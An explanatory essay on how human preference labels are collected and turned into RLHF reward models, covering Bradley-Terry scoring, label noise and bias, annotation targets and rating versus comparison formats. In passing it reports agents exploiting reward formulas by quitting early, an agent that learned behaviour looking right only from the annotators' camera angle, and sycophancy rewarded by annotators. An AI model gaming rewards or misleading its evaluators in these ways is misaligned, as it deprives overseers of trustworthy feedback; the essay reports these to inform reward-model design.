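# Choosing Human Feedback Data for Training Reward Models

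## How human labels become a reward model

A reward model takes an output of an AI system and returns a numerical score that estimates how good people would judge that output to be. Developers train it on human judgments, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. Chat assistants are the best-known products of RLHF, though engineers have also applied it to robots, games and image generators.

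The older approach is to write the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what formula would suit a household robot and list cases where a formula produced the wrong behavior, such as game-playing agents that quit early to avoid losing points. People who can't write the formula can often still tell which of two attempts went better. Two research groups independently built learning methods on that ability in 2011, and writers often cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the start of RLHF in its present form.

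### One prompt and two answers

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The developers have the assistant write two answers, one giving ten minutes and the other three, which would leave the yolk liquid. An annotator, a person who supplies judgments for training, reads both and picks the ten-minute answer. That recorded judgment is a label, and because it ranks one output above another, it is also a comparison. The training set keeps the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, but this detail is often discarded. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic that collected choices on an eight-point scale but kept only which answer was preferred. The chosen answer is only the one judged better of the two shown, so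 both may be wrong.

The reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added, which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number r. To connect these numbers with the labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

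loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the two egg answers equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the ten-minute answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

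The formula rests on a model of human choice in which each answer has a fixed worth, the annotator perceives that worth with a random error, and she picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. Kaufmann and colleagues show that if the error follows a Gumbel distribution, this model yields exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Disagreement is useful in this model because how often people go against the majority determines the distance between two scores.

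Annotators can also give a rating, a score for a single output on a fixed scale. Developers then train a regression reward model, which predicts the rating s directly and has a squared-error loss:

loss = (r(A) − s)²

A model minimises this loss by predicting the average rating that such an answer receives, so here the score does have a unit, points on the rating scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that its best regression model and its best Bradley-Terry model did about equally well, scoring 92.7 and 93.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better answer higher.

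With the reward model finished, the developers turn to the assistant itself. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the ideal case, in which

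new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / λ)

and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the ten-minute answer leads by 2 and λ is 1, its odds against the three-minute answer rise by a factor of e², about 7. No annotator takes part in this stage. Whatever the reward model took from the labels, mistakes included, is what the assistant now trains on.

### Reliability and validity

How far anyone should trust a reward model depends on the reliability and validity of its labels. Reliability is how consistently an item gets the same label when the same person or a different one labels it again. Validity is how well the labels measure what the developers meant to measure.

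Labels can be reliable without being valid. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and another as practical. An annotator who always reads it as informative will pass any consistency test, but her labels will measure the wrong quality if the developers wanted emotional support. Kaufmann and colleagues report a physical version of the problem, in which an agent learned a behaviour that looked right only from the annotators' camera angle.

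In early language-model work, researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%, but agreed with their paid annotators on only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. The annotators may have been applying a different standard or working carelessly, and the agreement figures alone are not enough to tell which.

### Random error and systematic bias

Random error is variation in labels that favours no particular kind of output, while systematic bias favours one kind, such as longer answers. They affect a reward model very differently, as simple arithmetic shows.

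Suppose the ten-minute answer's true reward is 2 points higher than the other answer's, so annotators who made no mistakes would choose it 88% of the time. If 10% of the labels flip at random, perhaps through misclicks, the recorded share falls to 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 80%, and the reward model fits a difference of about 1.4. The ten-minute answer still ranks higher, and would at any flip rate below one half, because random flips move every share towards 50% but not past it.

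Flipped labels shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones. If 10% of labels are flipped, no answer can win more than 90% of its labels, so the reward model learns a true difference of 5 as 2.1 and understates how much worse a disastrous answer is than a mediocre one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 by assuming in their formula that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to 5% flips because half of the random answers are right by luck.

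In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs from four public datasets, using models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%, as expected. The low end of that range is a large loss because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% that kept 79% of it would be right only 55% of the time. The experiment also swapped answers regardless of how hard the pairs were to judge, whereas real mistakes probably cluster on the hard ones. Still, theory supports the general finding that reward models can tolerate some label noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a model which matches the order of noisy labels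 closely enough will, with high probability, also match the order of the true rewards.

Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that annotators share. Suppose the annotators now compare the ten-minute answer with a longer one that also gives the right time but buries it in a history of the egg timer. The longer answer is truly worse by 0.3, so unbiased annotators would choose it 43% of the time. If they all unknowingly add 0.5 for length, the difference becomes +0.2 and they choose it 55% of the time. With a hundred labels, the observed share will typically be within about five points of 55%, and with ten thousand, within half a point, so the larger dataset makes the developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

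Training against the score then magnifies the mistake. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.1), training on the true scores would have cut the odds of the longer answer to a twentieth of what they were, but training on the biased scores multiplies them by about 7.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that working conditions could cause such bias, because annotators under sustained strain might favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If strain affects a fifth of the labels and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward model learns a reward difference of 0.12. These values are illustrative, and no one has measured the size of the effect in real systems. They also calculate how much shared conditions reduce the effective sample size, which is useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. A thousand annotators in groups of 200,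 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Once someone spots a bias, they can try to correct it. Lambert considers a preference for length or certain formatting fairly easy to detect and reduce in training. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, is harder because annotators like it too and the written instructions often do not mention it.

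### What the pipeline assumes

Ghafouri and colleagues set out three conditions for human labels to produce a working reward model. People must have a preference about the outputs, the task must capture that preference, and combining the labels must recover the true signal when annotators disagree.

All of this is plausible for the boiled egg. The same paper accepts that it is also close enough to true for many RLHF tasks, especially those with a clear difference in quality. The paper's doubts concern questions such as whether an answer is politically neutral, or whether it comforts someone in the right way. The interface always records a click, but on these questions an annotator may put a preference together on the spot from whatever catches her eye (a constructed preference), or may have no opinion and answer anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

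Combining labels hides the reasons behind them. A learned reward difference of 0.2 means that 55% of labels favour one answer. Everyone might lean slightly towards that answer, 55% of annotators might be firmly for it and 45% firmly against it, or a length bias might have tipped a comparison that should have gone the other way. The reward model learns the same 0.2 in each case, so nobody can work out the cause from that number.

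Using a single number also assumes that one scale can represent people's preferences. The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which shows that preferences fit a single utility function if they obey certain axioms. One of these, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, argues that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, since preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and have several dimensions. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, adds that developers treat labels as independent even when one person has produced a long run of them and her standards have shifted along the way. The lecture's judgment of the axioms is harsher than anything in Ghafouri and colleagues,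 but the two are compatible, because a useful score needs the axioms to hold only roughly, on the kind of question at issue, and not exactly, as the theorem requires.

### Irving and Askell on asking people

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) makes the best-known argument for learning values from human answers, and for worrying about those answers. It assumes that human values are too complex to write down as rules, partly because values are hard to separate from facts. For instance, a system can follow a rule that mentions gender only if it can recognise gender, and commercial classifiers that misclassified 1% of white men misclassified up to 34% of black women. But people who cannot state their rules can still judge cases, so the paper proposes asking them many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another, training a model on the answers,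 and optimising the AI system against that model.

Irving and Askell do not think people answer such questions reliably and accurately, so they see uncertainty in the human answers as well as in the machine learning. Some questions need knowledge the annotator lacks or more reasoning than a person can manage, and some have answers that depend on local custom. Irving and Askell also expect direct answers to mostly reflect what psychologists call Type 1 thinking, which is fast, heuristic and biased. They wanted answers that draw on slow, deliberate Type 2 thinking as well. The wording of a question matters too. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement of the paper, cites evidence that people judge the wrongness of an action differently depending on whether the question includes the word "morally".

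Irving and Askell would like to aim for the answer a person would give if she had her biases pointed out to her, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. They acknowledge that it may not be well defined for real people, and they expect disagreements to persist even then.

One proposed way to collect labels is debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The label is then based on arguments the judge has heard. A good judge might reach conclusions she could not have found alone, but a biased one might favor whichever side appeals to her bias. AI systems of the time could not conduct such a debate, so the proposed experiments used people in every role. In one informal trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with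 the lying debater because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out about the misunderstanding. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that careful deliberation cannot make a label reliable when the judge is answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

### Human labels in 2026

Developers now also use two substitutes for human labels, AI feedback and automatic checks. In AI feedback, a language model picks the better answer using written criteria. In an automatic check, a program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or confirm that every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, and developers can train on the result. Automatic checks work only for tasks with a testable answer. AI feedback covers more tasks, but people still have to write the criteria and decide whether the AI's judgments are good. According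 to Lambert, AI judges also tend to score lower than conventional reward models on tests designed for reward models. The categories overlap, too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses its open set of human comparisons to train both Bradley-Terry reward models and generative ones, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it.

Lambert states that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and he describes the collection of human data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Cost is one reason to look for substitutes for human data. He estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks, and thinks developers have likely spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether.

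As of 2026, he adds, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of the methods behind it. Shen and colleagues similarly complained in 2024 that technical reports stress the quality of preference data but give almost no details about it. Anyone choosing such data today therefore has to rely on a few open datasets, older papers from the large laboratories, and research from fields that studied human judgment long before reward models existed.

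## Deciding what question the labels should answer

When a developer asks which of two answers is better, the annotator has to decide what "better" means. She could choose the answer she would rather have received (personal liking) or the one whose claims are truer and more complete (factual quality). She might instead judge whether each answer follows a policy somebody else wrote (compliance with a written rule), how well off it leaves the person being helped (that person's interest), or whether it was right to give him that answer, whatever he gained from it (moral acceptability).

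### Two answers about stopping a medicine

A man tells a chat assistant that he has taken sertraline, an antidepressant, for a year and now feels well. His next appointment is three weeks away, and he wants to know if he can stop taking it tonight.

Answer A congratulates him on getting through a hard year, urges him to keep taking the tablets until he sees his doctor, and warns that stopping suddenly is extremely dangerous. Answer B is dry. It lists dizziness, nausea and disturbed sleep as possible effects of stopping suddenly, adds that depression can return, and explains that doctors usually lower the dose in steps over several weeks, for example by halving it first.

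Answer A exaggerates, since the usual withdrawal symptoms are unpleasant but rarely dangerous. Suppose also that the developers have a rule against describing dose changes. An annotator might then label the pair like this:

| Target | Question for the annotator | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal liking | Which answer would you rather receive? | A | It is short and warm |
| Factual quality | Which answer is more accurate and complete? | B | A exaggerates the danger |
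| Written rule | Which answer follows the rule on medicines? | A | B describes a dose change |
| Interest of the person | Which answer will probably leave him better off? | A | He stays on his dose until a doctor can help him stop |
| Moral acceptability | Which answer is it more acceptable to give him? | B | A frightens him with an exaggeration, even if for his own good |

The labels are invented, and a reader could dispute some of them. For example, someone who dislikes praise from software would rather receive B. But if five annotators each answered a different question from the table without saying so, A would win by three labels to two, and a Bradley-Terry model would score A about 0.4 higher than B, a difference that doesn't correspond to any of the five questions.

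In a similar example from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), a tired user asks for health advice, and the preferred answer depends on whether the annotator prioritizes accuracy, referral to experts or calming the user.

### Own view or written guideline

Developers also have to decide whose standard the annotator applies. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a single view set out in a guideline. Personal liking requires descriptive annotation and rule compliance requires prescriptive annotation, but the other three targets allow either. For moral acceptability, for example, developers can ask annotators what they themselves find acceptable, or write down what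 counts as acceptable and ask annotators to apply it.

Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 annotators split at random into three groups. The group that answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" had an average agreement of 74%. The group that used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech reached 94%. A control group that answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition, reached 73%. A short definition evidently does little to raise agreement, and annotators who get nothing more seem to fall back on their own opinions. The 94% is evidence that people can apply a common standard, but they would agree just as well if the standard were bad.

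When annotators disagree under a guideline, the disagreement can be traced either to an annotator who misapplied the guideline or to a guideline that was unclear or incomplete. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, improved its instructions, partly by directing annotators to concentrate on major errors, and unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%.

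When annotators give their own view, disagreement may come from real differences of opinion, which the developers wanted to learn about, or from carelessness. Own-view labels also need a survey-sized sample to represent a population, and few projects can afford one. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

No guideline covers every case, however. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), annotators must still interpret the user's request, match it to principles that may be vague, and decide which principle comes first when they conflict. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends that annotators also record which guideline they relied on for each item. If the annotator who chose answer A had noted "no dose changes" beside her label, the developers would know she was not rewarding the exaggeration.

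### Different readings of "helpful"

In many labelling tasks, annotators choose the more helpful answer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe different readings of "helpful", and these would split the annotators here in a way that consistency tests would not reveal. Annotators who take it to mean informative will choose B, those who take it to mean kind will choose A, and those who take it to mean actionable could choose either, since A gives one clear instruction for tonight and B describes how people come off the drug.

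The remedy for such a disagreement depends on its cause. If annotators interpret the criteria the same way and still disagree, their values may differ, and developers could consider training models that adapt to different users. If they interpret the criteria differently, adapting to each of them would only preserve the misunderstanding, and Ghafouri and colleagues advise fixing the question instead. To tell which is happening, developers can ask annotators how they interpret the criteria. They can also use differential item functioning analysis, a technique from psychological testing for finding items that two groups answer differently even though the groups match on the quality being measured.

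Some datasets' annotation instructions partly determine what the labels mean. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators had to mark down answers in the wrong language and check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* told annotators to focus on substance, then used a language model to classify their written reasons for their choices. Factors close to helpfulness appeared in 90.1% of the reasons, style in 5.9% and sycophantic factors in 1.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that the guidance worked. It may have, but people do not always know what swayed them, and annotators told to focus on substance are unlikely to give style as their reason.

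### One overall judgment or several criteria

Developers can ask annotators for a single overall rating or for separate judgments about specific qualities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important, while another group checked the same answers for ten types of error. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a reward model trained only on such ratings would probably penalize false statements only slightly.

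Asking annotators to check for errors separately helps, but their general impression of an answer can still affect which errors they report. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong prompt, annotators reported more factual errors in it, although they had been told to judge the facts independently of the prompt. In another experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make some answers more assertive. Compared with the researchers' own careful checks, crowdworkers missed factual errors more often in the assertive answers.

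Separate criteria help explain why people disagree. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to judge 23 pairs of answers. The participants agreed 62.1% of the time on which answer was better overall, but 92.3% of the time on individual attributes. The sample is small, and the researchers picked 21 of the pairs because language models had disagreed about them. However, 21 language models acting as judges showed a similar but smaller gap across 50,013 pairs, with 74.0% agreement overall and 88.2% on attributes. People can agree that answer A is warmer and answer B more detailed and still choose differently, because they weigh warmth and detail differently.

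Agreement was high on average but weaker on factual accuracy. When two of the language models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Differing priorities therefore only partly explain the models' different choices when factual accuracy is at issue.

If people agree so well on the parts, developers might collect only those labels and compute the verdict from them. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with invented rules, including a school meal policy and a pet code for apartment buildings. Some participants marked which of three features, such as high sugar content, an item had. The researchers counted the item as breaking the rule if any feature was marked. Other participants read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

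The share of people reporting a violation differed between the two procedures, which logically should give the same result. The difference averaged about 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and about 10 for a dress code and a set of forum rules. People were more willing to say that a feature was present than that somebody had broken a rule, perhaps because they gave the accused the benefit of the doubt. Training models on the feature labels reduced their accuracy at judging violations as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise.

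For the rule on medicines, developers should show annotators the rule and ask whether the answer breaks it. If developers ask only whether the answer mentions a dose and infer violations from that, the reward model will probably be stricter than the annotators intended. Judgments on separate criteria, such as whether the answer mentions a dose, are still worth collecting as a record of the annotators' reasons.

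### Stating the context

Even when all labelers judge answers against the same target, the right label can depend on facts missing from the prompt. Answer A serves the man's interest if he is willing to wait for his appointment. If he will stop tonight regardless of advice, Answer B serves him better because it describes a gentler way to stop.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, argue that missing context of this kind helps to explain why annotators agree on only about 65% of two-way comparisons. They propose judging in two steps. The first is to settle the context, such as who the user is or what he wants the answer for, and the second is to compare the answers within that context. They show that the error in the estimated score difference between two answers is at most

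Σ p(z) × |D(z) − D′(z)| + Σ |D′(z)| × |p(z) − p′(z)|

where z is a possible context, p(z) its probability given the prompt, and D(z) the true score difference in that context. A dash marks the model's estimate. The first sum is the error from judging badly within a context and the second is the error from guessing the context badly.

Misjudging how common each context is can reverse a label by itself. Suppose A is better by 1 point for a man who will wait and B is better by 2 for a man who won't, and that 80% of the people who send this message will wait. A's average lead is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A reward model that scores both cases correctly but weights them equally gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 and ranks B higher. If the task states whether the man will wait, this proportion no longer has to be estimated.

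To test whether models can use a stated context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two answers and two contexts, and the preferred answer switches with the context. For a prompt asking for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, the preferred answer is an essay on nutrition and history under one context and an essay on the food industry under the other. People who checked 100 examples agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

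Without the context, models could only guess, as intended. When the context was a short sentence stating what mattered, the accuracy of an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters rose from 51.0% to 86.7%. After further training that included these data, it reached 98.5%, compared with 90.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. However, models did not always follow the context. Several still preferred good answers when given an added instruction to rate poor ones higher.

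The gains were much smaller on ordinary human preferences. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, the specially trained model's score rose from 77.2% to 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers. It reached 90.9% only when GPT-4 had also seen which answer the user preferred, which reveals part of the result. The experiments are good evidence that models can learn to use a stated context, but they do not directly measure how much more human annotators would agree if developers stated the context. The synthetic examples are also mostly in English and only one turn long.

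### Who should judge

Laypeople can judge which responses they personally like if they resemble the assistant's intended users. They can also apply a written rule if they have training and enough time to consult it, unless the rule depends on technical knowledge.

Judging factual quality requires experts. A layperson could easily find A's confident warning more convincing than B's list of symptoms, which is the mistake Hosking and colleagues observed in crowdworkers. A pharmacist or psychiatrist would notice that A's warning is exaggerated.

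It is harder to decide who should judge the man's interest. A clinician knows the risks of withdrawal, but people who have come off antidepressants know what a three-week wait is like and whether a frightening message makes someone wait or stop asking for advice. Developers would do well to recruit both. Röttger and colleagues describe a precedent from research on online abuse, in which a project asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them.

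Laypeople are suitable judges of moral acceptability, but no single group can speak for everyone. Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgments about broken rules to vary with culture, place and time, and they recruited all their participants from one crowdwork site. A broad sample should include the people who would bear the consequences. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, an error that a panel without Black annotators could easily miss.

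### Whether the question imposes the developer's values

Developers largely decide the result before any annotator starts work, because they choose the question. If they ask about the written rule they get A, and if they ask about factual quality they get B. Leaving the question open only passes this choice of values to the annotators, who may choose differently from one another and leave no record of it.

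Anthropic took roughly this approach in 2022, when it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Buyl and colleagues later compared the harmlessness part of that dataset with 21 principles for chatbots. In pairs where at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, annotators had chosen the other answer 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because the annotators had never been asked to apply those principles and GPT-4o, not a person, decided which answer each principle favoured. But the result does suggest that annotators given an open question apply standards that the developers did not choose and cannot easily identify.

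Röttger and colleagues offer a better defence of choosing the question deliberately. They argue that a written guideline lets other people see which view went into the data and challenge it. This works only if developers publish the guideline, and Lambert notes that they seldom do. OpenAI released its full labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but the document later disappeared, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

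Publishing the rule also doesn't let outsiders change it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a single guideline may disregard minority views if marginalised people are left out of the process. Patients could help write the rule on medicines, which would partly address this objection, but the developers would still choose which patients to ask.

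## Choosing between comparisons, ratings and other forms of feedback

Once developers know what they want judged, they have to decide how the annotator records her judgment. Suppose she is judging the factual quality of the two answers about stopping sertraline. She could choose the more accurate answer (a comparison), and perhaps say how large the difference is. She could score each answer from 1 to 5 (a rating) or put several answers in order (a ranking). She could also write an accurate answer herself (a demonstration), edit the exaggeration out of answer A (a correction), or state a general point, such as "answers that exaggerate danger are bad" (a description).

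### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant, which can differ for each prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer about sertraline, but not to the answers about eggs, would leave the Bradley-Terry loss on every comparison unchanged. In practice the model assigns some level to each prompt, because it computes all its scores with the same weights, but the labels can't be used to check that level.

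Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does no harm in reinforcement learning. In the ideal case, the constant multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, which cancels because the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the assistant gives the same answers.

A comparison doesn't record how good either answer is, which matters when developers use a score on its own, for example to discard every training example below some standard. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the best Bradley-Terry model gave the answers in RewardBench scores from −33.50 to 2.65, and nobody could tell from a score of −5 alone whether an answer was good. The regression model's scores mostly stayed within the rating scale of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Comparisons also don't show when both answers are bad. If both told the man to stop his tablets tonight, an annotator could still pick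 the politer one, and the reward model would learn only that it was preferred to the other.

### What ratings add

A rating indicates how good an answer is on an absolute scale, but it also depends on how each annotator uses that scale. For example, a lenient annotator whose ratings average 4.2 might give the worse of two answers a 4, while a strict annotator whose ratings average 2.5 gives the better answer a 3. A regression reward model trained on these two labels would learn the wrong order. If either annotator had compared the two answers directly, her leniency or strictness would have applied to both and cancelled out.

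Developers can correct for this by standardising, which means subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by the standard deviation of her ratings. If the lenient annotator's standard deviation is 0.5 and the strict one's is 1, the ratings become −0.4 and +0.5, which puts the answers in the right order. The correction assumes that the two annotators saw answers of similar quality. If the strict annotator gave lower ratings because she happened to see worse answers, standardising erases a real difference. It also replaces each answer's level on the scale with its position relative to the annotator's average, so developers lose some of the information they wanted from ratings.

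People also tend to bunch their ratings. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), crowdworkers rated answers from a small language model on a 7-point scale. About 80% of the answers scored above the midpoint, and many received a 7. Two answers rated 7 may well differ in quality, but raters can't give the better one a higher score.

### Rankings and ties

Ranking five answers produces ten pairwise comparisons, but all ten come from one person's single look at the answers, so misreading one answer can make up to four of them wrong. A ranking also cannot record a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas separate comparisons might reveal this inconsistency.

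A reward model can learn from rankings using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, she has a 67% chance of picking the best answer first and a 73% chance of then picking the better of the remaining two. The correct ranking therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%.

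Ties are awkward because the usual Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner and a loser. Bansal and colleagues let annotators call two answers equal and then left those pairs out of the reward model's training. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, researchers at the chip company Nvidia did not allow ties, because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences instead of sitting on the fence. The only way out was an option declaring neither answer valid. Developers can also keep a tie and count it as half a win for each answer. With d as the difference between the two scores, the loss becomes

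loss = −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d)

which is smallest when d is 0, so training pulls the scores together.

Training a reward model to score tied answers equally is right only if the annotator meant that the answers were equally good. She may instead have meant that both were very bad, in which case they could still differ a little, or that she couldn't tell. Forcing a choice removes this ambiguity but leads to some guesses. Guesses are harmless if they split evenly, since the reward model then learns a difference near zero, but annotators who can't decide may favour whichever answer they read last.

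### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

A developer with a set of ratings can convert them into comparisons by declaring the answer with the higher rating the winner. To see if this gives the same result as asking for comparisons directly, Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers and had 13 crowdworkers rate the answers one at a time and 13 others compare them. Four people judged each item, and the analysis combined the labels of three. The converted ratings disagreed with the comparisons on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model, did both tasks on 42,000 pairs, the disagreement was 58%. (The paper's introduction has these two figures the wrong way round.)

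These figures count a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement. Scaled to 1,000 pairs, the results were:

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 406 | 420 |
| Tie in the ratings only | 275 | 297 |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 175 | 194 |
| Opposite winners | 142 | 89 |

Ties explain most of the disagreement. Human annotators gave equal ratings in 408 of the 1,000 pairs (counting those that also tied in the comparisons), so converting their ratings would leave about 590 usable pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave equal ratings in 57.4% of cases, which would leave 426. In the human data, 415 pairs had a winner in both formats. The winner was the same in 273 of these and different in 142, about a third.

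A third is still a lot, but the ratings and the comparisons came from different people, and people often disagree even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table have 63.1% agreement. Changing both the format and the people therefore produced about as much agreement as changing only the people. The format probably still has some effect of its own, because the ratings and comparisons each came from a panel of three, and two panels should agree more than a panel and a single person. The experiment cannot show how large that effect is, but the headline figure greatly overstates it.

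Bansal and colleagues think people pay attention to different qualities when rating answers than when comparing them. They also had annotators rate both answers side by side on the 7-point scale, and the winners differed from those in the separate ratings for 58% of the 500 pairs. Seeing the answers together may change what people notice, although ordinary disagreement could again account for much of this difference. Annotators' explanations show no consistent pattern. For one pair, those who compared the answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down. In a pair described in the paper's abstract, annotators rated the denser answer higher but preferred the more accurate one when comparing.

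The pairs with opposite winners tended to be close in quality. Mislabelling such a pair does less harm than mislabelling one with a large difference, so developers who convert ratings might reasonably keep only the pairs whose ratings are far apart.

### Testing a model in the format it was trained on

Bansal and colleagues also found that the format of the test can change which reward model looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, a small language model generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Annotators then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model.

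When people judged answers by comparison, an answer picked at random from the 64 won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained reward model's pick won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's pick won 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the ratings-trained model's pick scored 5 points above a random one, and the comparison-trained model's pick scored 4.3 points above. The researchers conclude that each test favours the reward model trained on the same format.

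The evidence for this is stronger on one test than on the other. The difference of 0.7 points over 553 prompts on the rating test is well within chance, so that result is a draw rather than a win for the ratings-trained model. The comparison-trained model's lead on the comparison test was larger, at 5.9 points. That model may have learned better from its data (46,500 comparisons, against 24,600 ratings), and the rating test may have been too coarse to show the gain. Still, its lead almost vanished when the test format changed, and a developer who ran only the comparison test would have missed this.

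A reward model can also score higher on a test when the same judge labelled both the test and the model's training data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the best model came within about 2 points of a strong rival on hard test items labelled by people, but scored 11 to 19 points lower than the rival on those labelled by GPT-4. The rival's training data seems to have included GPT-4's judgments.

### Rating first and comparing second

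The Nvidia researchers collected both ratings and comparisons from the same annotators. Each annotator read a prompt and two answers, and rated both answers on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. The annotator then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. Three to five annotators did each task.

Ratings and comparisons agreed far better here than in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness ratings, and 93% of strong preferences went with a difference of 3 or 4 points on the scale. This may be largely because annotators rated the answers before comparing them. An annotator who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 would look careless if she then preferred the second, so her comparison partly repeats her ratings. Measuring how much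 would require asking a second group to compare before rating.

Even when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the combined comparisons favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. This is the main practical argument for asking annotators for both ratings and comparisons, since they have already read the answers and one more question takes little time.

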